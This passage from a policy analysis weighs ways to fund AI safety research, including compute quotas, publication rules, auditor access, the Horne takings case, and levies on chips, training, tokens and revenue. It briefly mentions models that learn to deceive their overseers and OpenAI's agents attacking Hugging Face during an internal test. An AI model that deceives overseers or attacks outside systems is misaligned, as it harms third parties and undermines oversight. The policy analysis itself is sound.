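If a law counts chips, a developer could still meet the minimum by assigning its oldest ones to safety. Suppose that 25,000 of the developer's 100,000 chips are old, and each new chip does four times as much work as an old one. Assigning all the old chips to safety would meet a 25% minimum but provide less than 8% of the developer's computing capacity. This is a realistic concern, since OpenAI's superalignment team reportedly ended up with the company's oldest hardware. A law should count the work that chips can do over a period, and perhaps require a mix of new and old ones, since some experiments won't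 run on old hardware.

The total is also uncertain. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer OpenAI's or Anthropic's models to their own cloud customers and share the revenue. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes it as debatable whether the capacity used for this belongs in a count of the developer's compute. Suppose cloud partners use 50,000 chips to serve the developer's models, on top of its own 100,000. If the regulator ignores the partners' chips, the developer must use 70,000 of its own for customers. If the regulator counts them as serving customers but leaves them out of the total, the developer needs only 20,000 of its own for customers. After setting aside 25,000 for safety, it has 55,000 for capability research, more than it had before the law. Adding the partners' chips to both the customer count and the total brings the total to 150,000, with 37,500 for safety and 7,500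 for capability research.

A law would also have to specify whether people who use a free chatbot count as customers. They are outside the company, so serving them keeps compute away from capability research. But a developer with too few paying customers could meet the minimum by offering more free use.

None of these problems makes a mandate unworkable, and tax authorities deal with worse ones. Auditors who could see how a developer schedules work on its chips should be able to catch large misstatements, and the AI Futures Project thinks interviews with protected whistleblowers might be enough if the penalties were harsh. It also argues that fixed shares are harder for a government to abuse than rules that depend on an assessor's judgement of risk, because fixed shares apply equally to every frontier developer and a false count is easier to prove than a biased opinion.

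The group admits that fixed shares slow development mostly while models are still relatively weak, when delay is least useful. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) proposes waiting for evidence of danger. The government would identify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. Once a developer crossed a threshold, incentives would encourage it to move compute and staff out of that work and into safety research, protection for society, or wider use of existing AI. This would burden developers less if the danger never appeared. But safety research would get nothing extra until someone detected the danger, and research often takes years to produce useful results. Any reward for moving resources into safety research would also require a definition of safety research.

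### Telling safety research from capability research

Inspectors can count chips, and cloud providers can often tell whether a job is training a model or serving customers, but neither can easily tell why someone is training a model. A safety team and a capability team may run the same experiment on the same model but plan to use the result differently.

The AI Futures Project expects most research to advance both safety and capabilities. For example, teaching a model to notice its own mistakes makes it safer, because it is less likely to act on a false belief, but also makes it better at writing software and more profitable. A tool for looking inside a neural network might expose a hidden goal and also explain a failure at mathematics.

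Part of the problem is that the developer knows more than the regulator. It can describe an experiment in whatever way satisfies the rule, and an official who has never trained a frontier model may be unable to object. Good auditors with access to internal records could fix much of this. But the self-correction technique serves both purposes, so even with perfect information someone would have to decide how much of it counts as safety research.

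The existing counts show how much depends on that decision. Anthropic counted evenly mixed work as capability, and Gan points out that its figure also relied on best-effort labels. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, an outside count, instead rounds each title's estimated probability of being safety research to yes or no, so a title that scores 51% counts fully as safety and one that scores 49% doesn't count at all. That is tolerable for spotting trends, when nobody gains from gaming it, but if $440 million a year depended on the answer, developers would very quickly change their titles to qualify.

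Dividing mixed projects in proportion would be fairer, but each team could dispute the split. If a developer called every project 60% safety and 40% capability, the claim would be hard to disprove case by case. Over 25,000 chips, the difference between 40% and 60% is 5,000 chips, which is as many as the developer could openly use for capability research under the full proposal, so it would be strongly tempted to stretch the definition.

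### Publication instead of classification

The AI Futures Project proposes requiring the developer to publish whatever it does with the safety compute, so that the regulator doesn't have to decide what each experiment is for. If the developer uses 5,000 of its safety chips for capability research, it pays the full cost and its rivals get the results free.

Requiring developers to share findings made with the safety compute discourages them from using it for capability research. A developer that wants a lead over its rivals has little reason to produce findings that those rivals can free ride on.

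But some of the incentive remains. The developer learns its results before anyone else, and a lead of two or three months could matter in such a fast-moving industry. A finding may also suit the developer's own models better than its rivals', and the developer can withhold the code that would show rivals how to adapt the finding if that code reveals its architecture. A law could shorten the developer's lead by setting a deadline for publication, though researchers need some time to check their work.

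Publication also doesn't stop the whole industry from moving faster. If a safety project publishes a method that makes training 10% cheaper, no developer gains on the others, but all of them can train stronger models for the same money, including developers in countries with no such law. The AI Futures Project proposes that the US publish all its AI research only as part of an international agreement, so it limits the domestic rule to safety work. Some safety results are also dangerous in themselves. A detailed account of how to bypass a model's safeguards helps the people they are meant to stop, so the list of exceptions would have to include more than architecture.

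A more damaging objection, which the AI Futures Project itself raises, is that developers would keep their best systems out of research they had to publish. A company would not want to use its production code and newest algorithms in an experiment if publication could reveal them, so it might run its safety research on older or simplified models instead. Developers would then publish plenty of honest but less useful research.

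The objection holds for some of the most urgent research but not for much of the rest. Researchers can often start developing a new method for interpreting neural networks on a small model, and outsiders can improve it once they see the code. But finding out whether this year's largest training run is teaching a model to deceive its overseers requires access to that run. METR's planned work at OpenAI is of this kind. If a rule counted only fully open work, a developer would have to fit such studies into the 5% left for capability research, where they would compete with everything else.

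Allowing more redaction would bring the newest systems back in. But the public can't check redacted work, so somebody must again decide whether the developer is using it to hide a capability gain, a job the proposal gives to the auditors. Publication therefore makes the classification problem smaller but doesn't remove it. If 80% of the work is open, auditors can concentrate on the other 20% instead of judging all of it.

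The AI Futures Project also offers an alternative it considers competitive, in which developers could keep their safety research private. Auditors would check that the work was safety research and estimate how much the company would gain by using any capability insights from it in its frontier models. The government would adjust the minimum according to those gains.

Suppose the auditors conclude that 25,000 chips of safety research produced insights that would have taken 5,000 chips of capability research to find. To reach the 5,000 figure, they must judge how well the insights will work in a model that doesn't exist yet and what the developer would have discovered anyway. The developer knows more about both questions and benefits from a low estimate. Few people could make these judgments well, and most of them probably work for the developers.

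It is also unclear which way the government should adjust. A large spillover could justify a lower minimum, because the safety work speeds up the capability progress the law is meant to slow, but it could equally justify a higher one, because the developer gets some of its contribution back. Estimates of the spillover are still useful because, in Gan's model, uncertainty about whether safety work also advances capability does more damage to a fixed rule than uncertainty about how productive safety research is.

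Auditors with access to a developer's code might do better to check whether its next model uses methods that came out of private safety work than to predict whether it will, because checking is easier. Auditing can also be combined with publication, so that developers publish the work done with most of the compute and keep experiments that need the newest systems private but audited. Starting at 5% makes sense because the AI Futures Project chose a level at which it would not matter much if developers spent the whole amount on capability research. The increase to 25% should wait for evidence that the rules work.

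### Donating compute to non-profits

Donating compute to outside researchers removes much of the developer's incentive to disguise capability work as safety research, but it creates a problem of scale. A single developer's donation of 25,000 chips would provide about 40 for each of the estimated 600 people who did technical safety work worldwide in 2025. Some groups could use thousands of chips, but many would first need engineers who know how to run experiments of that size.

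Donated chips also don't give a non-profit access to the donor's unreleased models. The non-profit could study released models and repeat published experiments on a larger scale, but it would need a separate right of access to examine unreleased ones.

The law would also need rules on who can receive contributions. A developer could otherwise favour groups that rarely criticise it, or help set up new ones. Even the OpenAI Foundation might qualify to receive OpenAI's compute. The law could require that recipients have no financial tie to the donor, or it could have a public body distribute the compute, as the UK AI Security Institute distributes money in the Alignment Project.

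### Lending staff

Secondment, in which developers lend researchers to outside bodies, is attractive because people who have trained frontier models are scarce and most of them work for frontier developers. Neither Bengio and his co-authors nor the AI Futures Project proposes making it compulsory. Fist and colleagues mention using incentives to move talent as well as compute. None of these sources provides a draft compulsory scheme that a legislature could start from.

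If a law made a developer with 2,000 technical staff lend 5% of them for a year, it would supply 100 people, a sixth of the 2025 estimate of how many people work in technical safety research. A developer that could choose whom to lend would send the people it could best spare. If a regulator chose instead, it would have to know who was good, and the developer could say, often truthfully, that its next model depended on those people. Some of them would resign rather than go. A workable compromise might be for the developer to put forward 200 volunteers with stated skills and for the host organization to pick 100.

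The host would also have to direct the visiting researchers' work. If they kept reporting to their old managers, only their location would change. A public host such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, for which Fist and colleagues recommend a budget of at least $84 million a year, would need its own senior researchers to set useful tasks. Without them it would struggle to use 100 visitors, although an agency that already had plenty of senior researchers would need the visitors less.

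Pay makes the conflict of interest hard to avoid, because much of a researcher's compensation can be company shares. If the shares keep vesting during the secondment, the researcher profits when the employer does well and loses when a critical report damages it. If vesting stops, the best people won't volunteer. OpenAI's old exit agreements, which threatened vested equity, show how much power a company can have over people even after they leave. A researcher on loan also expects to return and may want a promotion.

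The host could keep secondees off assessments of their own employer, but they would then be studying its rivals, who would object to showing unreleased models to a competitor's staff. Even a researcher who tries to keep every secret can't forget which approach failed at another company. Secondees would therefore be most useful on shared tools, public tests and published research, which don't require access to any company's secrets.

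A narrower duty looks more practical. Evaluators examining a model need engineers who can explain the code, find the right records and help run tests. A law could require the developer to provide a set number of hours of that help within a few days of a request. The engineers would remain the developer's employees and do a defined job, and the evaluators would quickly notice if the developer sent someone unhelpful. This would provide much less labour than 100 full-time researchers, but a regulator could enforce it.

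### Access to models and records

Bengio and his co-authors argue that regulators should require frontier developers to give outside auditors on-site access from the start of a model's development. The auditors should be able to inspect the model's internal workings, which they call white-box access, and to train it further, which can reveal abilities that ordinary testing misses.

The AI Futures Project distinguishes several levels of auditor access. An auditor might see only public information, or question the company and have it run particular tests. A higher level gives the auditor the same access to internal systems as an employee, which the group says is similar to what METR has had at Anthropic. Auditors could also work inside the company or monitor its compute directly, for instance through devices attached to the network, though this monitoring could expose customers' data.

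Requiring developers to provide access avoids most of the difficulties of requiring them to contribute a share of their compute. It uses few chips, nobody has to classify the developer's research, and auditors can tell immediately when they can't open a file. The case for a legal requirement is also stronger for access than for compute, because researchers can rent compute elsewhere but can get access only from the developer.

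Developers pick their own evaluators under the voluntary arrangements of 2026, so the most important change a law could make is to let someone else pick them. The AI Futures Project suggests that the government could certify independent auditors, much as it approves the bodies that accredit colleges, or use an agency of its own. It notes that giving an agency the power to compel audits may require an act of Congress. Representatives of rival companies would know what to look for, but they have the same conflict of interest as secondees and a stronger motive to find fault. Auditors who depend on the developer for their fees may go easy on it, so a public body should hire them even if developers pay.

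Requiring developers to give auditors access does not automatically give researchers the access they need. Auditors check whether a developer is obeying the rules or whether a model is dangerous, while a researcher may want to spend six months investigating an odd result without knowing where it will lead. A law meant to support research would have to reserve some access for people who choose their own questions. It would also need a fair way to select them, because there will be more applicants than places.

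Confidentiality is the best argument developers have against broad access. The AI Futures Project itself says that US developers are far from secure against spies working for other governments, and every additional account gives those spies another way in. Having auditors work on site with company equipment reduces the risk. AI systems could also do some of the auditing, and the group points out that operators can wipe the systems' memories afterwards. But developers should not be able to use confidentiality to suppress findings. A law could give them a fixed period, such as 30 days, to remove specific technical details, with someone outside the company settling disagreements. Without a deadline, a developer could agree to full access but delay the report until the model was out of date.

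### Raisins and the law on taking property

In the United States, requiring developers to give up compute could trigger the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. The closest precedent is *Horne v. Department of Agriculture*, a June 2015 case in which the Supreme Court ruled that a federal raisin program was a taking, according to Legal Planet's *Breaking News Supreme Court Rules Federal Agricultural Program a Taking* (2015).

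A programme meant to stabilise the raisin market required growers to set aside part of their crop for the government without payment, 47% in 2002–03 and 30% the following year. A committee owned these raisins and could export them, sell them to public agencies or give them to charity. Growers received whatever money was left after expenses and export subsidies, but in one of the two years there was none. When Marvin and Laura Horne refused to hand over their raisins, the government fined them about $480,000, the raisins' market value, plus a penalty of just over $200,000.

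The Court held that this was a clear physical taking, in an opinion reproduced by FindLaw. It said the constitutional protection covers movable goods as well as land, and that the government had taken the raisins even though growers might receive some leftover revenue. The government argued that growers who disliked the rule could plant something else or sell their grapes for wine. The Court replied that the government does not do growers a favour by letting them sell raisins, so it cannot make them give up their rights in return. Eight of the nine justices agreed on these points. Justice Sotomayor dissented, partly because the growers kept a right to the leftover revenue.

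In its opinion, the court distinguishes taking property from regulating its use, though it concedes that a limit on raisin production might cost a grower as much as handing over part of the crop. Courts judge restrictions on use by a more flexible test and often uphold them without compensation. They could therefore treat a law that takes 25,000 chips from a developer quite differently from one that restricts the chips' use, even if the developer loses as much under both.

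A law that transferred ownership of the chips to the government or a non-profit would look much like *Horne*. A law that required the developer to use the same chips for its own safety research would look more like a restriction on use, because the developer would keep the chips and run the research. The 70% minimum for customers is probably safer still, since the developer also keeps the revenue. A developer could still argue that limits this severe amount to a taking under the flexible test, but that would be much harder to prove.

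Donated computing time falls in between. The developer would still own its chips, but outsiders would use them for free. In *Horne* the Court recalled an earlier case in which New York had made a landlord accept a cable company's equipment on her roof, and it repeated that case's warning about a government requisitioning apartments as offices. Reserving a quarter of a data centre for other people's experiments resembles that. But the developer would be providing a service for a limited time, and computing time is less tangible than cable equipment or raisins. A compulsory donation would be at serious risk in court, though the developer wouldn't be certain to win.

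The AI Futures Project's version is legally safer because the developer can choose between donating compute and using it for research that it publishes. A developer that can comply without giving anything away can hardly claim that the law forces it to donate. Unlike a raisin grower told to make wine instead, the developer can stay in the same business and keep using the same chips.

That defence depends on whether the publication rule is lawful, and *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) supports the government on this point. In that case, the Supreme Court accepted that a company seeking permission to sell pesticides could be required to disclose information about their dangers. Chief Justice Roberts distinguished it from *Horne* by writing, "Raisins are not dangerous pesticides; they are a healthy snack," as quoted in Verdict's *Raisins, Regulations, and Politics in the Supreme Court* (2015).

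Frontier AI models are more like pesticides than raisins are, particularly after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Requiring developers to disclose test results about a model's dangers as a condition of selling it seems fairly secure. Requiring them to publish everything they learn using a quarter of their compute goes further, because it would include trade secrets that have little to do with the hazards of any product. *Horne* also quotes an old ruling that the government can't use a patented invention without paying, so the protection is not limited to physical objects. Requiring access for auditors raises a similar question about how closely the demand relates to the danger. A legislature would also need to consider the other takings cases the Supreme Court has decided since 2015.

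If the government lost such a case, it could still require developers to provide compute, but it would have to pay for it, normally at market value. At $2 an hour, it would owe the developer in the example about $440 million a year, and taxpayers would bear a cost that the law had meant for the developer. Courts do not ordinarily treat a tax as a taking, so Congress could instead tax the developer $440 million and use the money to buy the compute, if someone was willing to sell it.

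## Levies on chips, compute, use or revenue

To tax developers instead of taking their chips, a legislature must first choose a base, the thing it taxes. It could tax chip sales, the computation that goes into training, customers' use of models, or AI revenue. It could also charge every large developer a regulatory fee. A tax raises

revenue = rate × base × (1 − a)

where a is the share of the base that companies move or reclassify to avoid paying.

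Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...* (2026). A 0.1% levy on that would raise $725 million if nobody avoided it, more than philanthropists gave to AI safety in 2025. It would raise about $508 million if companies avoided 30% of it. Doubling the rate to 0.2% would raise no more if avoidance rose from 30% to 65% as a result.

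At rates this low, few companies would go to much trouble to avoid the levy. It would add $10 million to the cost of a $10 billion data centre, which is hardly a reason to build in another country. A bigger worry is that companies could avoid it cheaply on paper, for example by having a foreign subsidiary buy the equipment.

The base also determines which developers pay most. Suppose two developers each have 100,000 identical chips. One uses 80% of them for training and research and earns $1 billion a year, while the other uses 30% and earns $5 billion. The table shows how they would split a $60 million levy, assuming that the number of tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write) is proportional to the number of chips serving customers.

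| Base | Developer that mostly trains | Developer that mostly serves customers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | $30 million | $30 million |
| Training computation | $44 million | $16 million |
| Tokens | $13 million | $47 million |
| Revenue | $10 million | $50 million |
| Equal fee | $30 million | $30 million |

A revenue levy takes five times as much from the second developer as from the first, even though the second does less than half as much research. That may be fair if the aim is to charge companies that can afford it, but it makes little sense as a charge for advancing capabilities.

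### Chips and data centres

A tax on chip sales, such as the GPU tax that Jones raised, would give tax authorities few returns to check, because only a few companies make advanced chips. Either the chip maker or the company that buys the chips could file. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists a tax on computer equipment, which data-centre operators would pay, and a tariff or export fee on AI chips, which importers and exporters would pay. An export fee would invite a lawsuit, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

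A chip levy based on the invoice price would have two problems. Google designs chips for its own data centres, so the tax authority would have to estimate a price for chips that nobody sells. A company that does sell chips could cut their price and charge more for the software and networking equipment sold with them. A fixed charge per chip solves both problems but encourages companies to buy fewer, more powerful chips, so a charge per unit of computing capacity makes more sense.

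Companies can't hide a large data centre, but they can build the next one abroad and use it over the internet. Faivre and Cen warn in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that taxes on data centres' electricity or water could lead companies to do this in search of the lowest rate. Data centres take years to build, though, and distance slows responses to users, so a low levy probably wouldn't drive many abroad.

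A chip levy discourages buying chips for any purpose. A weather service and a university group studying AI safety would pay the same rate as a frontier developer. Exempting safety research would again raise the problem of defining it. The levy would also not apply to chips already in use, which favours established developers over newcomers. Anyone planning to expand would hurry to buy chips before the levy began.

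Capital investment is a broader base, but it includes spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's spending on warehouses. It also misses developers that rent their equipment. When Anthropic rents equipment, for example, the owner would file the return, and Anthropic would pay only if the owner raised the rent.

Electricity is easier to measure because utilities already meter it. Faivre and Cen report that Virginia lawmakers approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. Separating electricity used for AI from electricity used for everything else is much harder. Faivre and Cen give the example of a search engine, whose results can indirectly become training data. An electricity levy also rewards efficiency, which helps the local grid but has little to do with how dangerous a model is. A developer that did twice as much computation per kilowatt-hour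 would pay half the levy on the same training run.

### Training computation

A levy on training targets the activity most closely linked to new capabilities. The developer would report how many operations each training run took, and its cloud provider could confirm the number. A legislature could then value those operations at the average market price of cloud compute, which works even when the developer owns its chips. SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), used this method. The bill, which never became law, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train and cost over $100 million at market prices. A 1% levy on a run at the $100 million threshold would raise $1 million.

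A 1% levy on all of Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure would raise about $180 million a year at the spending rate of the first half of 2026. The same levy on its training spending alone would raise less.

If the levy started at 10^26 operations, a developer could avoid it by stopping training just short of that and improving the model afterwards. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* avoids this problem in its own definition of a frontier model by counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total.

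A 2023 proposal for a data tax avoids counting operations. It uses the number of parameters in a model, meaning the values that training adjusts, and the amount of data:

charge = parameters × bytes of training data × γ − allowance

Here γ is a price that varies with the type of data, and the charge can't fall below zero. Anyone who continues training an existing model pays the difference between the new charge and the old one, so splitting a training run into stages doesn't reduce the total charge.

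The proposal illustrates this with a language model of 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of text. With no allowance and γ set at about 1.27 × 10^−16 dollars, the charge is $1 billion. At the same γ, the charge for a skin-cancer detector with 800,000 parameters and 7.2 gigabytes of images would be 73 cents. The gap is so large because the formula multiplies the number of parameters by the amount of data, and both are small for specialised models.

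The charge depends heavily on what counts as data. Developers discard much of the raw text they collect. If one threw away 99% of it and paid only for the rest, its charge would fall from $1 billion to $10 million. Models can also learn from text that other models wrote, or from their own attempts at a task, and lawmakers would have to decide whether to count that. A developer could also build one system out of several smaller models, each within the allowance.

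In the example, the tax is about 200 times the cost of the training run. A rate that high would stop most developers from training such a model, so it would raise almost nothing. The proposal lists safety research as one possible use of the money, alongside a basic income and retraining for workers, but a research programme could not rely on revenue from a tax designed to stop the activity it taxes.

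Size is also an imperfect guide to danger, because the first company to build a much more capable model probably adds more risk than the tenth company to match it. A levy could allow for this by starting at models, say, 30% of the size of the largest existing one, with a rate that rises with size. But companies often keep the size of their models secret, so a developer might not know its own rate until the regulator had collected everyone's figures.

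Developers can move training abroad more easily than services for customers, because they can bring back the finished model as a file. A country could tax every model sold there, including those trained abroad, but it would need records from foreign data centres. A training levy also encourages developers to use more computation after training instead, for example by letting a model work longer on each question.

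### Tokens

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a surcharge on the tokens an AI company sells, set as a percentage of the bill. At a rate of 10%, a company that charged a customer $1 for tokens would owe the government 10 cents.

The cloud company that runs the model would calculate and report the tax in up to three stages. First it would check the number of tokens without examining the model. If that failed, it would apply a standard rate based on average use. The last resort would be a white-box audit.

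The checks matter because only the AI company can see everything a model generates for a customer. Several studies that Irwin and colleagues cite point out that the company could therefore bill for more tokens than the model used. A tax would tempt it to report too few tokens to the government. But that would leave evidence, since a company that billed customers for 100 million tokens and paid tax on 80 million would have two sets of records that don't match.

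Irwin and colleagues don't assume that the cloud company is independent of the AI company. Google, for instance, is both. They would apply the same requirements to a combined company, but it would then audit itself at every stage, and the government would need its own inspectors.

Another difficulty is that tokens aren't a standard unit. Models divide the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, and the number varies between languages. Irwin and colleagues would therefore set separate rates for different families of models. This seems less of a problem than they suggest for a tax on the amount billed, since a customer who pays $1 owes the same 10 cents whether the sentence contained 50 tokens or 100. The unit matters more in the second stage, where average use replaces an actual count.

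The token tax's best feature is that it applies where the customer is, so moving the servers abroad doesn't avoid it, and countries without frontier developers or large data centres can collect it too. But a company that downloads a free model and runs it on its own computers buys no tokens and so avoids the tax. Irwin and colleagues list this as a problem for further research.

They would also tax only final use, so a chatbot sold to another business would be exempt. That prevents repeated taxation when one company builds on another's product, but it could greatly shrink the tax base. If a developer sold $10 billion of tokens, 80% of them to businesses, a 10% tax would raise $200 million instead of $1 billion.

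The token tax does not apply to training, so it discourages consumers from using AI more than it discourages companies from developing it. Irwin and colleagues judge that the token tax poses a low risk to innovation and a tax on computing operations a high one, but they did not measure these risks. They propose the token tax to protect public finances and living standards if AI displaces workers, not to fund safety research.

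### Revenue

Companies already report their revenue to tax authorities, so a levy on it would require little new administration. A tax on profits would miss the developers that matter most. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are unprofitable and therefore pay no federal corporate income tax, according to Ramzanali. A revenue levy would reach them, though an unprofitable company would have to pay it with investors' money or by borrowing.

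OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, according to its chief financial officer (Sherwood News, *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*, 2026). A 1% levy on $20 billion would raise $200 million, about 20 times the size of the AI Safety Fund. In September 2026, Axios cited unnamed sources who put the figure at nearly $70 billion (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*), which would bring the levy to about $700 million. If that report is right, the amount owed would depend heavily on whether the law used last year's revenue or this year's.

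A levy on AI revenue is easy to calculate for a company that sells only AI. Microsoft and Google also build AI into office software, so the levy needs a rule for how much of each subscription counts as AI revenue. It also needs a rule for sales through cloud partners. If a partner sells $10 billion of access to a developer's model and keeps 20%, the developer's revenue could be counted as $10 billion or $8 billion. A developer might also lower its domestic revenue by selling access cheaply to a foreign subsidiary that resells it at full price.

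A 2026 bill from Representatives Greg Casar, Sara Jacobs and Valerie Foushee would charge a major AI company 2% of the value of its tokens or 3% of its AI revenue, whichever is more (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). Revenue would include certain transactions with affiliated companies. These rates would apply when unemployment is 5% or less and would increase as unemployment rises above that level.

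Under these rates, a developer with $10 billion of AI revenue would owe $300 million unless its tokens were worth more than $15 billion. The token tax would therefore mostly matter for companies that gave away a lot of AI or bundled it with other products without a separate price. But the government would have to put a value on tokens that nobody had paid for.

A revenue levy discourages selling AI, though a 1% levy does so only slightly. It doesn't apply to a model that a developer keeps for its own research, however dangerous the model is. For example, OpenAI earned no revenue from the internal test that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

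### Where the 2026 proposals would send the money

Osmonbekov and Faivre and Cen describe several American plans to tax AI. ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy* describes a European plan from Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral.

| Proposal | What it would tax | Stated use of the money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| House bill from Casar, Jacobs and Foushee | Tokens or AI revenue | Jobs in housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care |
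| Senator Ron Wyden's plan | AI data centres | Partly help for workers displaced by AI |
| Senator Elizabeth Warren's plan | AI companies, partly by energy use | Workers |
| Senator Mark Kelly's AI Horizon Fund | Contributions from technology firms | Workers, infrastructure and the environment |
| Senator Bernie Sanders's bill | Shares in AI companies | Payments to the public, health care, education, housing and the environment |
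| Mensch's levy | AI revenue in Europe | New content and the cultural sector |

AI safety research is not among the stated uses. The American plans mostly respond to fears of job losses, while Mensch is trying to settle a dispute over copyright. Under his proposal, AI providers would pay the levy in return for protection from liability for training on material accessible online.

Sanders's bill in the U.S. Senate, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, is the most ambitious proposal. A company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI would issue new shares to the Treasury until the government owned half of it, so a company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million. Besides developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the bill covers companies that run AI data centres or produce the equipment for them, though Osmonbekov describes it as a one-time tax on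 those three developers. A company that later issued more shares, including to employees, would owe the government a matching number.

A fund would hold the shares, and Congress could spend up to 5% of their average value each year, less the cost of running the fund. If the shares were worth $500 billion, that would be up to $25 billion a year. A commission would also use the government's votes to put people on company boards, with instructions to promote public safety, worker welfare and other goals. Those directors could press a company to do more safety research, which might achieve more than a grant, but their instructions wouldn't require them to.

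Any of these taxes could pay for safety research if Congress reserved part of the money. A 3% tax on OpenAI's stated $20 billion would raise $600 million a year, and 5% of that would be $30 million, three times the size of the AI Safety Fund. Supporters of the main programme probably wouldn't object much to losing such a small share. But the research budget would then be tied to a tax whose rate depends on unemployment.

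### Fees for regulation

The charge closest to taking effect is in New York. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to receive developers' safety reports. The department will divide the cost of administering the law among large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue.

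The act requires developers to pay "in pro rata shares" but doesn't specify what the shares are proportional to. Suppose the office costs $10 million a year and five large developers fund it. Equal shares would be $2 million each, but if the shares were based on revenue, a developer with half the group's revenue would pay $5 million. Both amounts are very small for companies of this size.

Each developer must file a statement every two years that identifies its owners and contacts. The penalty for failing to file or correct it is $1,000 a day, on top of any fee owed. That penalty alone would not deter a company with $500 million in revenue, but the law also forbids large developers to operate a frontier model in the state without filing and paying. A developer could not avoid these rules by moving its servers to another state, because the law covers models deployed even partly in New York.

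A fee like this does little to discourage developers from training models or selling access to them. Once a developer is over the threshold, training another model doesn't raise its fee if the total is split equally, and more sales would raise it only slightly if the total is split by revenue. The fee is also too small to make it worthwhile for a company close to the $500 million threshold to delay sales.

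Early drafts of California's bill SB 1047 would have allowed a similar fee. The April 2024 draft would have created a Frontier Model Division to review developers' safety certificates and issue guidance. The division could have charged fees up to the reasonable cost of its work. The fees would have gone into a Frontier Model Division Programs Fund, which the division could spend only with the legislature's approval. A later draft kept the fund and placed the division under a new board.

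By August, the California Legislature had removed the fee. The version that both houses passed kept the board but dropped the division and its fund. Developers would instead have hired their own auditors every year from 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed this version, as a California State Assembly committee later noted.

Limiting the fee to the cost of regulation made it easier to pass. California's constitution requires a two-thirds vote of each house for a new tax but exempts charges that only cover reasonable regulatory costs, so the April draft needed only a majority. The fee could cover only the division's own costs, so it could not fund research. The same draft planned CalCompute, a public computing cluster mainly for research on using large AI models safely, but a fee large enough to build it would probably have counted as a tax.

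New York's charge has the same limit. The office could probably use the money to hire someone who understands the reports it receives, but it would be much harder to describe a university grant for developing a new way to detect deceptive models as a cost of administering the act.

The line between regulation and research isn't always clear, because inspectors need tests to run on new models, and inventing those tests is research. Faivre and Cen argue that a tax on AI could give regulators a steady income, which they need because monitoring and auditing take expertise and governments struggle to compete with companies for experts. They also point out that many tools for auditing and evaluating AI are at an early stage. A regulator that can't yet measure what the law requires it to measure has a good case for spending some of its income on research.

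In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose a levy that would not involve a government. Companies would pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund run by an independent non-profit. The fund would choose and pay independent assessors, and those who worked with only one company would have to rotate after a set period. The main benefit is that companies would no longer hire their own assessors, whereas under SB 1047 they would have done so.

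They estimated in July 2025 that this would cost each leading company $10–50 million, based on capital spending of $19–100 billion. Spending has since grown so quickly that the same rate applied to the $725 billion for 2026 would raise about $360 million from four companies, if all of that counted as spending on AI. Using a percentage would let the fund grow with the industry, but there might not be enough qualified assessors to keep up.

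The plan depends on companies agreeing to pay, so it has the usual weaknesses of a pledge. A legislature could turn the contribution into a levy for assessments by making it compulsory. The levy would pay for research only if assessors could spend part of the money on developing better tests.

### Is a tax on compute wasteful?

The economist Brian Albrecht argues against taxing compute because companies use it to produce other things. Suppose an hour on a chip costs $2 and is worth $2.10 to a hospital. A 10% tax raises the price to $2.20, so the hospital doesn't buy the hour. The hospital loses the 10 cents it would have gained and the government collects no tax, which economists call a deadweight loss. Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees provided a theoretical basis for this objection in 1971 by showing that, under certain conditions, a government should tax what consumers buy and leave inputs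 untaxed. The token tax's exemption for businesses follows this advice.

The size of the loss depends mainly on the rate. For a small tax in an ordinary market, it is roughly

loss = ½ × e × t² × base

where t is the tax rate and e is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%. Take the $725 billion again and assume that e is 1. A 10% tax would raise about $65 billion and waste $3.6 billion, or nearly 6 cents for each dollar raised. A 0.1% levy would raise about $725 million and waste only around $360,000, or a twentieth of a cent per dollar. Because the rate is squared, a rate 100 times lower causes a loss 10,000 times smaller.

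These figures leave out the cost of collecting the tax, and they are too low if using compute benefits people other than the buyer, as when a company's discovery helps its competitors. But even if the true loss from a 0.1% levy were 100 times larger, it would be about 5 cents per dollar raised, which is easy to justify for research worth several times its cost. The objection is therefore weak against a small levy for research, though it is convincing against a high tax on compute.

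The objection also assumes that compute starts out untaxed. According to Ramzanali, data centres already get state sales tax exemptions, lower property taxes and faster federal tax write-offs. Where these breaks lead companies to buy more chips than they otherwise would, a small levy could correct part of that distortion instead of creating a new one.

Supporters of AI taxes also reply that training a dangerous model exposes people to harm without their consent. Faivre and Cen include catastrophic risk among the harms they consider, but they doubt that a tax suits every harm and consider privacy and discrimination poor candidates. If a training run does more harm to outsiders than good to the developer and its customers, discouraging it is a benefit.

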